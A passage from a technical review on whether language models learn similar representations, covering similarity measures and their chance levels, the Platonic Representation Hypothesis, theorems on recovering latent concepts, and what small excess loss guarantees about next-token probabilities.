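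### Other comparisons across seeds

Van der Wal and colleagues examined the intermediate representations, accuracy and weights of their fifty Pythia runs and concluded that language modelling is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

*Logic Before Language* (2026) trained three seeds of a model on 10 billion tokens each and computed CKA between every pair of layers within each model. The patterns of similarity between layers were very similar across seeds. Comparing these patterns is a much weaker test than comparing the representations themselves, because layer 5 can resemble layer 6 in two models even if layer 5 of one is unrelated to layer 5 of the other.

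Training history also affects similarity. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) trained 30 seeds of small transformers on artificial grammars. When the models learned part of the grammar before the whole, their representations of strings from that part were more similar across seeds. The effect appeared in two-layer transformers but not in four-layer ones.

### Scores from unrelated or untrained networks

CCA, CKA and Procrustes, the three standard measures that depend on all pairs of inputs or all directions, can give high scores to unrelated representations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) traces much of this to two causes.

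One is width. The sample covariances between unrelated representations are never exactly zero, and there are more of them in wider models. For n inputs and two unrelated representations with d independent coordinates of equal variance, their squares add up to about d²/n. It follows that linear CKA is roughly

$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With a width of 4,096 and 1,024 inputs, that chance level is 0.8. In real models, a few directions hold most of the variance, which lowers the effective width and therefore the chance level. The chance level of mutual nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n inputs. It doesn't depend on width, and is about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

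The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score expected by chance also rises.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model so that they no longer correspond to those of the other, and recompute the score many times. If the published figure is a maximum over layers, they take the maximum for each shuffle as well. With τ for the level that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed, a score s with a maximum of 1 becomes

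$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\Big(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\Big).$$

A striking example of inflated scores comes from Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*. This small study compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and the encoder of FLAN-T5, then repeated the comparison with untrained networks of the same architectures:

| Measure | Trained models | Untrained models |
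|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013 to 0.015 | 0.81 to 0.82 |
| Procrustes | 0.11 to 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.18 to 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.06 |

Training seems to destroy a nearly perfect match, as measured by CKA and Procrustes. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few coordinates with very large values, which dominate both measures in trained models. The small number of inputs probably matters too. The study used 12 pairs of related words and 12 pairs of synonyms, so at most 48 inputs, while the networks have widths of 896 and 768. Unrelated vectors with evenly spread variance would have a CKA of about 0.95 at these sizes, by the calculation above.

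The high scores of the untrained networks are therefore weak evidence of what those networks represent. The nearest-neighbour scores are more plausible, since they rise with training. Only this pair of models had the full comparison with untrained networks.

Shuffling doesn't control for every artefact. Almost any network will place two texts close together if they share many words, so two networks will agree on this without having learned anything in common. Shuffling destroys this agreement along with the rest, so the agreement is mistaken for real similarity. An untrained network is a better control for this artefact.

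### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim about similarity between models goes well beyond linear identifiability. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives and on different data, even different kinds of data such as text and images, converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

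In their main experiment, Huh and colleagues embedded 1,024 Wikipedia images with vision models and the images' captions with language models, then counted shared nearest neighbours. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, so on average fewer than two in ten neighbours were the same. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this score reflects strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

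They also prove convergence in an idealised world. The proof covers contrastive learners, which learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. At the optimum, the dot product of two embeddings is

$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b)=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c,$$

where P(x_a, x_b) is the probability that the two observations occur close together. If every image corresponds to exactly one text and vice versa, these probabilities are the same for both kinds of data. Two optimal learners then have the same distances between all embeddings and differ only by a rigid map.

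This conclusion is stronger than linear identifiability because the learner uses the same function f on both sides of the dot product. A language model takes the dot product of a context embedding f(x) and a token unembedding g(y). Its predictions determine f(x)·g(y) up to a constant for each context, but not the dot product of two context embeddings, so the proof doesn't carry over to next-token predictors. The proof also assumes an exact optimum, as the usual justification for the identifiability theorem does.

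### Re-examinations in 2026

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of text and images for 204 pairs of models. Before calibration, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models was 0.86 when similarity was measured by linear CKA and 0.89 when it was measured by Procrustes. Calibration lowered these correlations to 0.45 and 0.39, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

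In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned the evidence from neighbours. With only 1,024 inputs, even an input's nearest neighbours can be quite different from it, so models may agree just because no closer input is available. When the researchers increased the number of inputs to 15 million, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It stayed stable only when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of inputs. They concluded that text and image models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

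Pairs of models for the same kind of data scored much higher. With 1 million and 15 million inputs, pairs such as OpenLLaMA 3B and 13B still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Koepke and colleagues also gave six language models from different families long descriptions of images. Within each category of images, the distances between descriptions had almost the same order across the models, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

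These correlations are the strongest evidence in this group for similarity between language models. The theorem gives no reason to expect correlations this high, since it doesn't cover models with different vocabularies and, even where it applies, doesn't guarantee that distances are preserved. Some of the agreement may come from words that the descriptions share, and ruling this out would require an untrained or word-counting baseline.

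Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies reach different conclusions mainly because their measures differ in strength. Agreement on all distances implies agreement on neighbours, but not the reverse. They also find problems in both critiques. Calibrating a maximum over layers can hide a real trend, because the chance level of the maximum grows with a model's effective dimension. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign, so they regard convergence on distances as an open question.

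They attribute at least part of the collapse in Koepke and colleagues' results to the larger number of inputs. An input's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it among 15 million inputs than among 1,024, so the two scores measure different things. None of these corrections can settle a philosophical objection raised in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), that two networks can be aligned because they have learned the same spurious correlation, which need not represent anything real.

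### Carrying probes and steering vectors between models

Another way to compare models is to take a linear probe or a steering vector from one, map it into the other, and test whether it works there. A steering vector is added to a hidden state to shift the model's output towards a concept. Because the test uses new texts, the map can't succeed merely by fitting noise.

Probes and steering vectors need different transformations to move between models. If f(x) = A f′(x), a steering vector v′ in the second model corresponds to Av′ in the first, while probe weights w′ correspond to A^{−⊤}w′. The unembedding differences in the theorem transform as probe weights do. The two rules give the same direction for every vector only if A is a rotation or reflection, possibly with uniform scaling.

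Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, applied these rules to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used neutral text to fit affine maps between layers just before the middle of each model, then used the maps to transfer probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment. Because the models can have different widths, they fitted a separate map for each direction of transfer instead of inverting one.

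Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the target model's own performance above chance. For example, if the target's own probe ranks a true answer above a false one 90 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent, a transferred probe that keeps 85 per cent of that margin ranks them correctly 84 per cent of the time. Steering vectors kept less of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, though nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

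The theorem does not predict any of this success, because the models have different vocabularies, the layers are far from the output, and all three models were trained further after pretraining. The success also does not show that the whole representations are linearly related, because a probe uses only one direction out of thousands. If the map captured only the 50 strongest shared directions, a probe that lay mostly in their span would still work.

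Other experiments show partial transfer. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), a probe trained on Pythia-70M worked about as well on hidden states mapped from Pythia-160M as a probe trained on the larger model. Steering vectors that change the language of a response transferred between Gemma-2 2B and 9B. But sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features with only a few active at once, needed further training after the transfer. They depend on many directions together, so errors in the map are more likely to affect them.

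Cárdenas Piepereit trained nonlinear networks to convert middle-layer states from one model to another. For three pairs of decoder-only models, the converted state was closer to the correct target state than to 19 others in 45 to 50 per cent of cases, against 5 per cent by chance. For the FLAN-T5 encoder, the result was at chance. Replacing the target model's own states with the converted ones during text generation had a significant effect in only one of the three decoder-only pairs. A match well above chance therefore doesn't guarantee that the target model's later layers will respond to the converted states as they do to its own.

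Whether a steering vector appears to transfer between models also depends on the test. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) points out that most work on transferring steering vectors relies on coarse signs of success, such as whether a response contains a typical refusal phrase. A vector can pass such a test even if it reproduces little of its original effect.

### Why are models similar?

Identifiability can explain part of the similarity in the last layer. If two models assign the same log-odds to likely tokens, the parts of their embeddings that determine those log-odds must be the same up to a linear map. This fits the GPT-2 result, where the last layers were the most alike. But identifiability can't explain why probes transfer between middle layers of models with different vocabularies, or why a rotation aligns the representations of two Pythia seeds almost as well as a general linear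 map does.

Shared data is a plausible cause of much of the rest. Language models from different developers have learned from overlapping collections of web text, and their representations match each other much better than they match those of image models. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Roeder and colleagues, more data also made runs more similar. But shared data isn't sufficient. Nielsen and colleagues trained two-dimensional image classifiers with the same data and architecture, and one pair had a mean CCA of only 0.55.

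The evidence on architecture is mixed. In Cárdenas Piepereit's comparison of middle layers, CKA was 0.16 to 0.42 between decoder-only models and at most 0.11 between any of them and the FLAN-T5 encoder. When similarity was measured by nearest neighbours instead, the two ranges overlapped. FLAN-T5 also had a different training objective, so even a clear gap couldn't be attributed to architecture alone. Huh and colleagues add that models could become more alike for social reasons, because developers often want systems that mimic human reasoning and because designs that suit the available hardware are more likely to succeed.

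Huh and colleagues attribute the similarity to a combination of three pressures. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to contain the best solution, and training favours simple solutions. This simplicity bias could explain similarity that the loss doesn't require. It would also fit the trend towards greater similarity in wider networks, which Roeder and colleagues and Nielsen and colleagues both observed.

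The near-rigid match between Pythia seeds is more specific evidence for a bias of this kind. Stretching the embeddings in one direction and shrinking the unembeddings to compensate leaves the predictions unchanged but usually increases the total size of the two, whereas a rotation doesn't. If training favours small weights, it would therefore rule out most of the linear maps that the theorem allows and leave the rotations. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues found the same effect in theory when they penalised the size of both the embeddings and the unembeddings.

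Shi and colleagues prove a related result for a linear autoencoder. Its linear output layer can undo any invertible linear map applied to the representation, so the loss alone doesn't determine the distances between representations. The training procedure determines whether separate runs agree on those distances. Experiments on linear autoencoders confirmed the main predictions, but results on trained networks that don't meet the theorem's assumptions contradicted several of them. We can't assume that training biases the representations of large language models in the same way.

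Most of these comparisons change several factors at once. The transformer, Mamba and RWKV models that Michaelov and colleagues trained would allow a cleaner test, because they differ in architecture but share a vocabulary and training text. One could fit linear maps between their last layers, measure the error on held-out contexts and compare it with the error between seeds of one architecture. If the two errors were about equal, shared architecture could not account for much of the similarity. Measuring the logit distance between the same models would show whether models with closer predictions also have closer representations, as one would expect from identifiability.

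## Are the latent concepts behind text recovered when training is imperfect?

Imperfect training does not generally recover the latent concepts behind text. The theorems that connect a model's embeddings to these concepts assume a perfect predictor, but a model can predict almost perfectly while representing a concept badly or not at all. The most direct theorem for next-token predictors also assumes contexts that make the concepts almost certain, and the linear relation it describes can fail in those same contexts. Tests on real models can't settle the question, because nobody can observe the true concepts behind natural text.

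### Text generated by concepts

Comparing two models requires no theory of where text comes from, but recovering concepts does. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that latent concepts such as topic, tense and sentiment generate both the context x and the next token y:

$$p(x,y)=\sum_c p(c)\,p(x\mid c)\,p(y\mid c)$$

Each concept has a finite number of values, and c stands for a combination of one value from each concept. The concepts can depend on each other in any way, but the formula implies that, given c, the context carries no further information about the next token.

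The writer of the message "Another three-hour meeting. I am thrilled" may be sincere or sarcastic. Suppose the next token is either an exclamation mark or a full stop, and sincere writers use the exclamation mark 90 per cent of the time and sarcastic writers 10 per cent. To predict the next token, a model then needs only the probability that the writer is sincere.

Real text fits this scheme less well. The punctuation also depends on the writer's habits in earlier sentences, and if the message names a colleague again, the surname has to match the one used earlier. These details would all have to be part of c, though nobody would call them concepts.

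### The proof and its conditions

Liu and colleagues conclude that a perfect predictor's embedding is approximately a linear function of the log posterior, the list of log p(c|x) for every combination c. The proof starts from Bayes' rule, which holds for every c:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(c\mid x)\,p(y\mid c)}{p(c\mid x,y)}$$

Taking logarithms and averaging over c with weights p(c|y) gives

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(c\mid y)\log p(c\mid x)+b_y-h_y(x),$$

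where b_y is the average of log p(y|c), which does not depend on the context, and h_y(x) is the average of log p(c|x,y), which does. The next step subtracts the equation for a reference token y₀ from the equations for m other tokens. If the model predicts perfectly, the left-hand sides are its log-odds f(x)·d(y). With the unembedding differences as the columns of L, as in the proof of linear identifiability, the result is

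$$f(x)=A\,\ell(x)+b-L^{-\top}h(x),\qquad A=L^{-\top}R.$$

Here ℓ(x) is the log posterior, R has entries p(c|y_j) − p(c|y₀), b is constant, and h(x) contains the difference between h_{y_j}(x) and h_{y₀}(x) for each of the m tokens y_j.

This equation is exact. It requires a perfect predictor and the diversity condition, which makes L invertible and which large vocabularies very probably satisfy. The other conditions are there to make the last term small. Liu and colleagues bound each entry of h(x) by roughly 2·TV·|log ε| + δ, which depends on three quantities:

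- ε is the probability that the most likely combination of concepts is wrong, given the context and the next token. It has to approach zero. If the message about the meeting leaves a 60 per cent chance that the writer is sincere, ε is 0.07 after an exclamation mark and 0.14 after a full stop.
- TV is the total variation distance between p(c|y_j) and p(c|y₀), which measures how differently the two tokens bear on the concepts. It has to shrink faster than 1/|log ε|. If sincere and sarcastic messages are equally common, it is 0.8 for the two punctuation marks.
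- δ is the largest change in log p(c|x,y) from replacing one token with the other. It also has to approach zero, but here it is 2.5.

For this message the bound is above 5, while the log-odds of the exclamation mark are only 0.32. Earlier messages in the thread might reveal the writer's intent, but a context has to determine all the concepts at once. If it makes each of 100 independent concepts 99 per cent certain, the most likely combination has only a 37 per cent chance of being entirely right. Liu and colleagues cite unexpressed intent as a reason not to assume that text fully determines the concepts, yet their approximation still needs ε to approach zero.

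### Contexts that leave no doubt

We can also use the example to check how accurate the approximation is when the context makes the writer's intent clear. For these two tokens, the linear formula predicts that the log-odds of the exclamation mark are 0.8 times the log-odds that the writer is sincere.

| Probability that the writer is sincere | True log-odds of "!" | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|
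| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| 0.99 | 2.11 | 3.68 |
| 0.999 | 2.19 | 5.53 |

The formula is almost exact for the ambiguous message, where the theorem's conditions fail, and becomes less accurate as the context becomes clearer. Even when the writer is certainly sincere, the exclamation mark appears only 90 per cent of the time, so the log-odds of the exclamation mark can't exceed log 9, or 2.2, while the log posterior has no limit. A perfect predictor's embedding levels off in the same way as the log-odds, so no linear function of the log posterior can match it in very clear contexts.

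The condition on TV rules out this example only by requiring that tokens carry almost no information about the concepts. Suppose sincere writers use the exclamation mark 51 per cent of the time and sarcastic ones 49 per cent, so that TV is 0.02. When the writer is sincere with probability 0.999, the true log-odds are 0.04 and the formula gives 0.14. The error is small in absolute terms, but it is more than twice the true value.

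The problem is general because the entries of R are differences between p(c|y_j) and p(c|y₀), so small TV distances shrink the linear term Rℓ(x) as well as the error. For a fixed source of text, the TV distances are fixed, and contexts that are more informative about the concepts only increase |log ε|. Liu and colleagues state an exact equality at ε = 0, but the log posterior then contains the logarithm of zero. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a useful linear relation in the case it was designed for.

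In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and colleagues made the opposite assumption, that p(c|y) varies strongly from token to token, and concluded that A is invertible. The current version drops both the assumption and the conclusion. The matrix A could be invertible only if the number of concept combinations equalled the model's width, and 20 two-valued concepts already have more than a million combinations.

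### Separating the concepts

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, replace the list of combinations with a separate log posterior for each concept z_i:

$$f(x)\approx A\,\big[\log p(z_1\mid x);\ \dots;\ \log p(z_\ell\mid x)\big]+b$$

For 20 two-valued concepts, this list has 40 entries instead of a million. The theorem again assumes a perfect predictor and the diversity condition, and it also requires the entropy of all the concepts given the context to approach zero. For the ambiguous message, the writer's intent alone contributes 0.67 nats. A hundred independent concepts that are each 99 per cent certain together contribute 5.6 nats. A condition on TV has the same form as before, so the objection about uninformative tokens applies here too.

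Even if the formula held exactly, recovering the individual log posteriors from f(x) would be ill-posed, because many different sets of concepts and mixing matrices A give the same embeddings, especially when there are more concepts than dimensions. Liu and colleagues (2026) narrow the choice by assuming that only a few concepts are present in any context. They impose this sparsity on the exponentials of the features, because a log probability of zero means a concept value is certain, not that it is absent.

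### Tests with known concepts

Liu and colleagues (2025) ran simulations in which they chose the concepts, so they could check whether a network recovered them. They generated binary concepts with random dependencies, turned each combination into scrambled binary observations, and hid one observation at a time. A small network with three layers of 256 units learned to predict the hidden observation from the others. They then trained a linear classifier to read the concepts from the network's features.

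With three concepts, accuracy rose as the network received more observations, which left less doubt about the concepts. Linear classification also worked with four to eight concepts and with sparser or denser dependencies between them. Each setting had five runs with different seeds.

This shows that a linear classifier can extract the concepts from the features, but not that the features are linear in the log posterior. In the punctuation example, a classifier can separate sincere from sarcastic messages perfectly even where the linear formula is off by a factor of two. Because the simulated concepts have known probabilities, one could test the theorem more directly by computing the exact log posterior and fitting the features to it.

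### Tests on real models

Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a consequence of the theorem on real models. If a concept has a direction in the embedding space, a linear probe for that concept should align with that direction and not with the directions of other concepts. They used 27 concepts, such as male to female or English to French, each with 4 to 228 word pairs. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the paired words' representations and trained a probe to tell the words apart. The models included Pythia with 1 to 12 billion parameters, Llama-2 with 7 to 70 billion, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-R1.

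Probes lined up well with the direction of their own concept and much less with the directions of other concepts. The pattern remained when Liu and colleagues used half of the pairs for the directions and the other half for the probes. They also compared it with probes trained on shuffled labels. They found a similar pattern for eight more concepts, including positive versus negative and truth versus falsity.

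However, these results would be expected under many other theories. A probe trained to separate two groups of vectors tends to point along the difference between their averages, whatever produced the vectors. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. And the pairs consist of single words, which are about as far as possible from contexts that determine all the concepts.

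Liu and colleagues also tried to estimate the error term. They converted the outputs of the 27 probes into a single probability distribution over concepts and used it to estimate ε and TV. The largest value of TV·|log ε| was 0.086, which they take as evidence that the error is negligible. But their estimate of ε was 0.747, and the theorem requires ε to be near zero. The product is small mainly because |log 0.747| is only 0.29. With the same TV and an ε of 0.001, the product would be 2.0. They call their estimate a rough proxy for ε, and it can't be more than that because it treats concepts that can occur together as mutually exclusive.

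Both papers also test whether sparse autoencoders find the concepts without labels. Liu and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of autoencoder on the last layer of Pythia models, using 200 million tokens of text. For each concept, they then looked for the autoencoder feature that correlated best with the output of a supervised probe. The table gives these correlations, averaged over the 27 concepts.

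| Autoencoder | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.697 | 0.707 |
| Batch top-k | 0.686 | 0.704 |
| p-annealing | 0.742 | 0.762 |
| Structured (their own) | 0.752 | 0.771 |

The structured autoencoder scores about 0.01 higher than p-annealing, which is within the variation between runs. Its best score on the larger model, 0.995, was for the change from pronoun to possessive, as in "he" and "his". That concept has only four word pairs, and among 32,768 random features, at least one would probably have a correlation above 0.95 on those eight words.

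Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Gemma-3-1b and Qwen3-1.7B. Their best method reached correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80, against 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. The p-annealing autoencoder had scored higher than that in 2025 on the same concepts, so the size of the gap may depend on the scoring method. When they trained classifiers on the features with only a few examples from each of 113 datasets, their method often did better, but not significantly. It did better in nearly all settings on eight datasets that tested unfamiliar kinds of text.

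These correlations don't measure whether the true concepts were recovered. The probe and the autoencoder both use the same embeddings, so a high correlation shows only that their outputs agree. Human labels for sarcasm or topic would be more independent, but they record a reader's judgement, not the variable that generated the text. More text would not solve this either, because one could split "sarcastic" into two concept values that produce exactly the same text, leaving no way to tell from the text which description is right.

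### Mixtures or individual concepts

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove when a classifier recovers individual latent variables and when it recovers only mixtures of them. Next-token prediction is a form of classification, so the results are relevant to language models, but the assumptions are strong. The latent variables are numbers z₁ to z_n, the input determines them exactly, and they affect the true logits linearly:

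$$p(y\mid z)=\mathrm{softmax}(W^*z)_y$$

This avoids the problem with the log posterior, because the logits are linear in the latent variables by assumption. Let n′ be the rank of W*, which is the number of independent ways in which the latent variables affect the labels. What a classifier of width m recovers at the lowest possible loss depends on n′ and on further assumptions:

| Conditions | What the representation contains |
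|---|---|
| m is smaller than n′ | In general, a nonlinear distortion of the latent variables |
| m is at least n′ | A linear mixture of the latent variables, plus parts that don't affect the labels |
| m = n = n′, with non-negative activations and further conditions | One latent variable per coordinate, up to scale and order |
| m is at least n′, and few latent variables are active at once | A linear mixture that one can separate into individual variables, if the mixing matrix is suitable |

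For a language model, n′ would be the rank of the true table of log-odds, which nobody can measure. So we can't tell whether real models are wide enough for the linear result to apply.

The result for single coordinates requires that the latent variables are exponentially distributed, that the variance within each class is fixed, and that the representation has the smallest average squared length of all optimal representations. It also requires non-negative activations, but a language model's embeddings can be negative. The result therefore gives no reason to expect single coordinates of the last layer to correspond to concepts.

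Recovery is more promising when concepts are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Suppose three concepts contribute the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) to an embedding of width 2. The embedding (2, 2) could come from the third concept with strength 2, or from the first two with strength 2 each. If at most one concept is ever active, it must come from the third. In general, if at most k concepts are active, the embedding determines which ones are active and how strongly, whenever every set of 2k concept vectors is linearly independent. This could justify sparse autoencoders if the concepts behind text are sparse enough.

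Zhou and Klindt's simulations support the theory. When m = n′, all the networks recovered the latent variables up to a linear map, but only those with both sparse latent variables and non-negative activations represented one variable per coordinate. In another simulation, with n′ = 8, nonlinear networks predicted better than linear ones at widths below 8, and both kinds predicted almost perfectly at widths of 8 and 10.

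### A small excess loss is not enough

All these theorems describe models that reach the lowest possible loss. If a model's log-odds for the m chosen tokens differ from the true ones by e(x), the formula of Liu and colleagues (2025) has an extra term, L^{−⊤}e(x). As in the comparison of two models, this term can still be large when the KL divergence is small if the tokens are unlikely.

The four-token example with "couch" and "rug" swapped therefore also applies to concepts. Suppose the original model is the true source of the text, and the latent variables are the coordinates of its two-dimensional embedding. With unembeddings of length 10, the swapped model's excess loss is far below the 0.08 nats per token estimated for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base at the best-fitting loss floor. Yet a linear probe on the swapped model's embeddings can't fully separate the contexts that call for a floor covering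 from the rest.

A model can also ignore a concept altogether with little increase in average loss. Suppose the writer's sincerity is always clear from the context but affects only one token in a thousand, each time as in the punctuation example. A model that gives both punctuation marks a probability of 0.5 has an excess loss of 0.37 nats at those tokens, which is less than 0.0004 nats per token averaged over the whole text. Training on finite text therefore only weakly favors learning such a concept, even if it matters a great deal to readers.

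### Robustness and finite samples

Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, ask which recovery theorems still hold when their assumptions are only approximately true. They study independent, continuous latent variables that a smooth function turns into observations. If the function preserves the distances between nearby points exactly, one can recover the latent variables up to their order and sign. Buchholz and Schölkopf extend this result to functions that preserve these distances only approximately.

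Their proof has two steps. It first uses a theorem from the study of elastic materials: if a map is close to some rotation near every point, it is close to a single rotation and shift overall. A suitable choice of representation therefore recovers the latent variables up to a linear map and a small error. Independent component analysis then separates the variables, and Buchholz and Schölkopf prove that it still works when the mixture is slightly nonlinear. With Θ for the average departure of f from preserving distances, the recovered variables ŝ satisfy

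$$\mathrm{MCC}(\hat s,s)\ge 1-C\,\Theta^2.$$

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average absolute correlation between each true variable and the recovered variable paired with it. The constant C depends partly on the distribution of the latent variables. Halving Θ cuts the largest possible shortfall to a quarter.

Of all the representations that explain the data, the guarantee applies only to the one that best preserves distances. Finding it is a difficult optimisation problem that ordinary training isn't designed to solve.

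Other recovery theorems are brittle. For example, if the latent variables are Gaussian and f is piecewise linear, the data determine the variables up to a linear map. But piecewise linear functions can approximate any continuous function, including one that twists the latent space and leaves the distribution of the observations unchanged. Buchholz and Schölkopf built an approximation of such a twist and trained an autoencoder on the resulting data, starting from the correct twisted representation. Training replaced that representation with a simple rotation, even though the theorem guarantees that the data determine the correct one.

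The robustness theorem allows an imperfect f but assumes that the distribution of the observations is known exactly, whereas a finite sample gives only an estimate of it. When the observations lie on a surface in a higher-dimensional space, small errors in estimating that surface could lead to a wrong representation, unless the method also penalises sharp bends. Buchholz and Schölkopf leave finite-sample guarantees to future work. They cite studies of how much data independent component analysis needs, but those studies concern linear mixtures of independent sources.

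Neither the robustness theorem nor those studies cover next-token prediction. Text is discrete, concepts such as topic and sentiment depend on each other, and the training loss doesn't reward preserving distances between latent variables. A theorem that bounds the error for a language model would have to start from the model's excess loss on new text and also control the log-odds of unlikely tokens, which that loss barely constrains.

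## What else can be inferred from a small excess loss?

A small excess loss guarantees that a model's next-token probabilities are nearly right on average, so conclusions that depend only on such averages are nearly right too. It does not guarantee the accuracy of conclusions that depend on ratios of small probabilities, on rare kinds of text, or on contexts that never occur in the training distribution. Experiments show that small models with almost equal losses can differ widely in these respects.

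### From loss to probabilities

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of outcomes. If it is 0.1, no event, such as "the next word is a noun", can be more than 10 percentage points likelier under one than under the other. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance in terms of the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

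The same inequality holds between the average distance over contexts and the average divergence, which is the excess loss, because the square root is concave. If the excess loss is 0.02 nats per token, the average distance is therefore at most 0.1. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, whose excess loss is estimated at 0.08 nats using the best-fitting floor, the limit is 0.2.

Only a small share of contexts can be much worse than the average. A distance of 0.5 requires a divergence of at least 0.5 nats, so if the average divergence is 0.02 nats, at most 4 per cent of contexts can have a distance of 0.5 or more.

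The limit is nearly exact in some cases. Suppose "mat" and "floor" each have a true probability of 0.5, and a model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.02 nats and the distance is 0.1.

The guarantee disappears over long passages. KL divergences add up from token to token, so an excess of 0.02 nats per token becomes 20 nats over 1,000 tokens. Pinsker's inequality then gives an upper bound of 3.2 on the distance, which is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1. The bound reaches 1 after 100 tokens. The sharper Bretagnolle–Huber inequality doesn't help, since its bound at 20 nats is within about a billionth of 1.

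The distance over a long passage can be that large. If a passage consists of 1,000 independent choices between "mat" and "floor", a real passage contains about 500 "mats" and the model's contains about 600. Counting the "mats" would tell the two passages apart more than 99 per cent of the time. A model can therefore be close to the truth at every token and still produce long texts that are easy to distinguish from human ones.

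### Classifying text by its likely continuations

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) uses Pinsker's inequality to explain why models trained only to predict text are useful for other tasks. It considers "natural" tasks, which a linear classifier could solve using only the true next-word probabilities. For example, to tell whether a film review is positive, one could append "This movie is" to the review and give positive weights to the probabilities of words like "good" and negative weights to those of words like "boring".

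Suppose a classifier of this kind, with no weight larger than B, has an average loss of τ on the task. If a model's excess loss is ε, then the same classifier applied to the model's probabilities has a loss of at most

$$\tau+\sqrt{\frac{2B^2\varepsilon}{\gamma}}.$$

The number γ measures how well the training text covers the task. It is the largest number such that every context is at least γ times as common in the training distribution as in the task. In the proof, replacing the true probabilities with the model's changes the classifier's output by at most 2B times the total variation distance between them. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance in terms of the excess loss. Dividing the excess loss by γ accounts for the worst case, in which all of it falls on texts from the task.

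The second term of the bound shrinks with the square root of the excess loss, but the constants can be large. A classifier that always outputs zero has a hinge loss of 1. With B = 1 and γ = 1, an excess of 0.02 nats adds at most 0.2 to the hinge loss. But if reviews make up a thousandth of the training text and the words that indicate the class have only a tenth of the probability, B has to be about 10, and the second term is below 1 only if the excess loss is below 0.000005 nats. Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case is pessimistic. They also prove a version with a refined γ, which is close to 1 if the model's errors don't depend on the kind of text.

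Since nobody knows the true probabilities, they tested the idea with a small GPT-2 model's probabilities instead. They trained linear classifiers on several sets of features without changing the model. The table gives the classifiers' accuracies in per cent.

| Features | Film reviews, 2 classes | News articles, 4 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of one or two words per class | 78.7 | 75.4 |
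| Probabilities of up to 30 relevant tokens | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| Average unembedding, weighted by the predicted probabilities | 83.3 | 84.6 |
| Embedding f(x) | 87.5 | 90.7 |
| Random mixtures of all the probabilities | 67.5 | 58.5 |

Thirty probabilities are enough for fairly good accuracy, which supports the assumption that such tasks are natural. Adding a prompt such as "This movie is" raised the accuracy of nearly every set of features. The theory predicts this, because a prompt shifts probability to the words that help distinguish the classes, which allows a smaller B.

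The embeddings are the best features, but the theorem doesn't cover them. To include them, Saunshi and colleagues assume that the logarithm of the softmax denominator is a quadratic function of the embedding. Its gradient, the weighted average of the unembeddings, is then a linear function of the embedding, so any task that can be solved with the weighted average can also be solved with the embedding. In GPT-2 the quadratic formula fitted well, but the linear relation was weak. The best linear fit left 18 to 39 per cent of the weighted average's mean squared length unexplained, depending on the dataset.

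No argument based on KL divergence alone could extend the guarantee to embeddings. In the four-token example with "couch" and "rug" swapped, we can still identify the contexts that call for a floor covering by adding the probabilities of "mat" and "rug", but not by using a linear probe on the swapped embeddings.

### Almost equal losses, unequal accuracy

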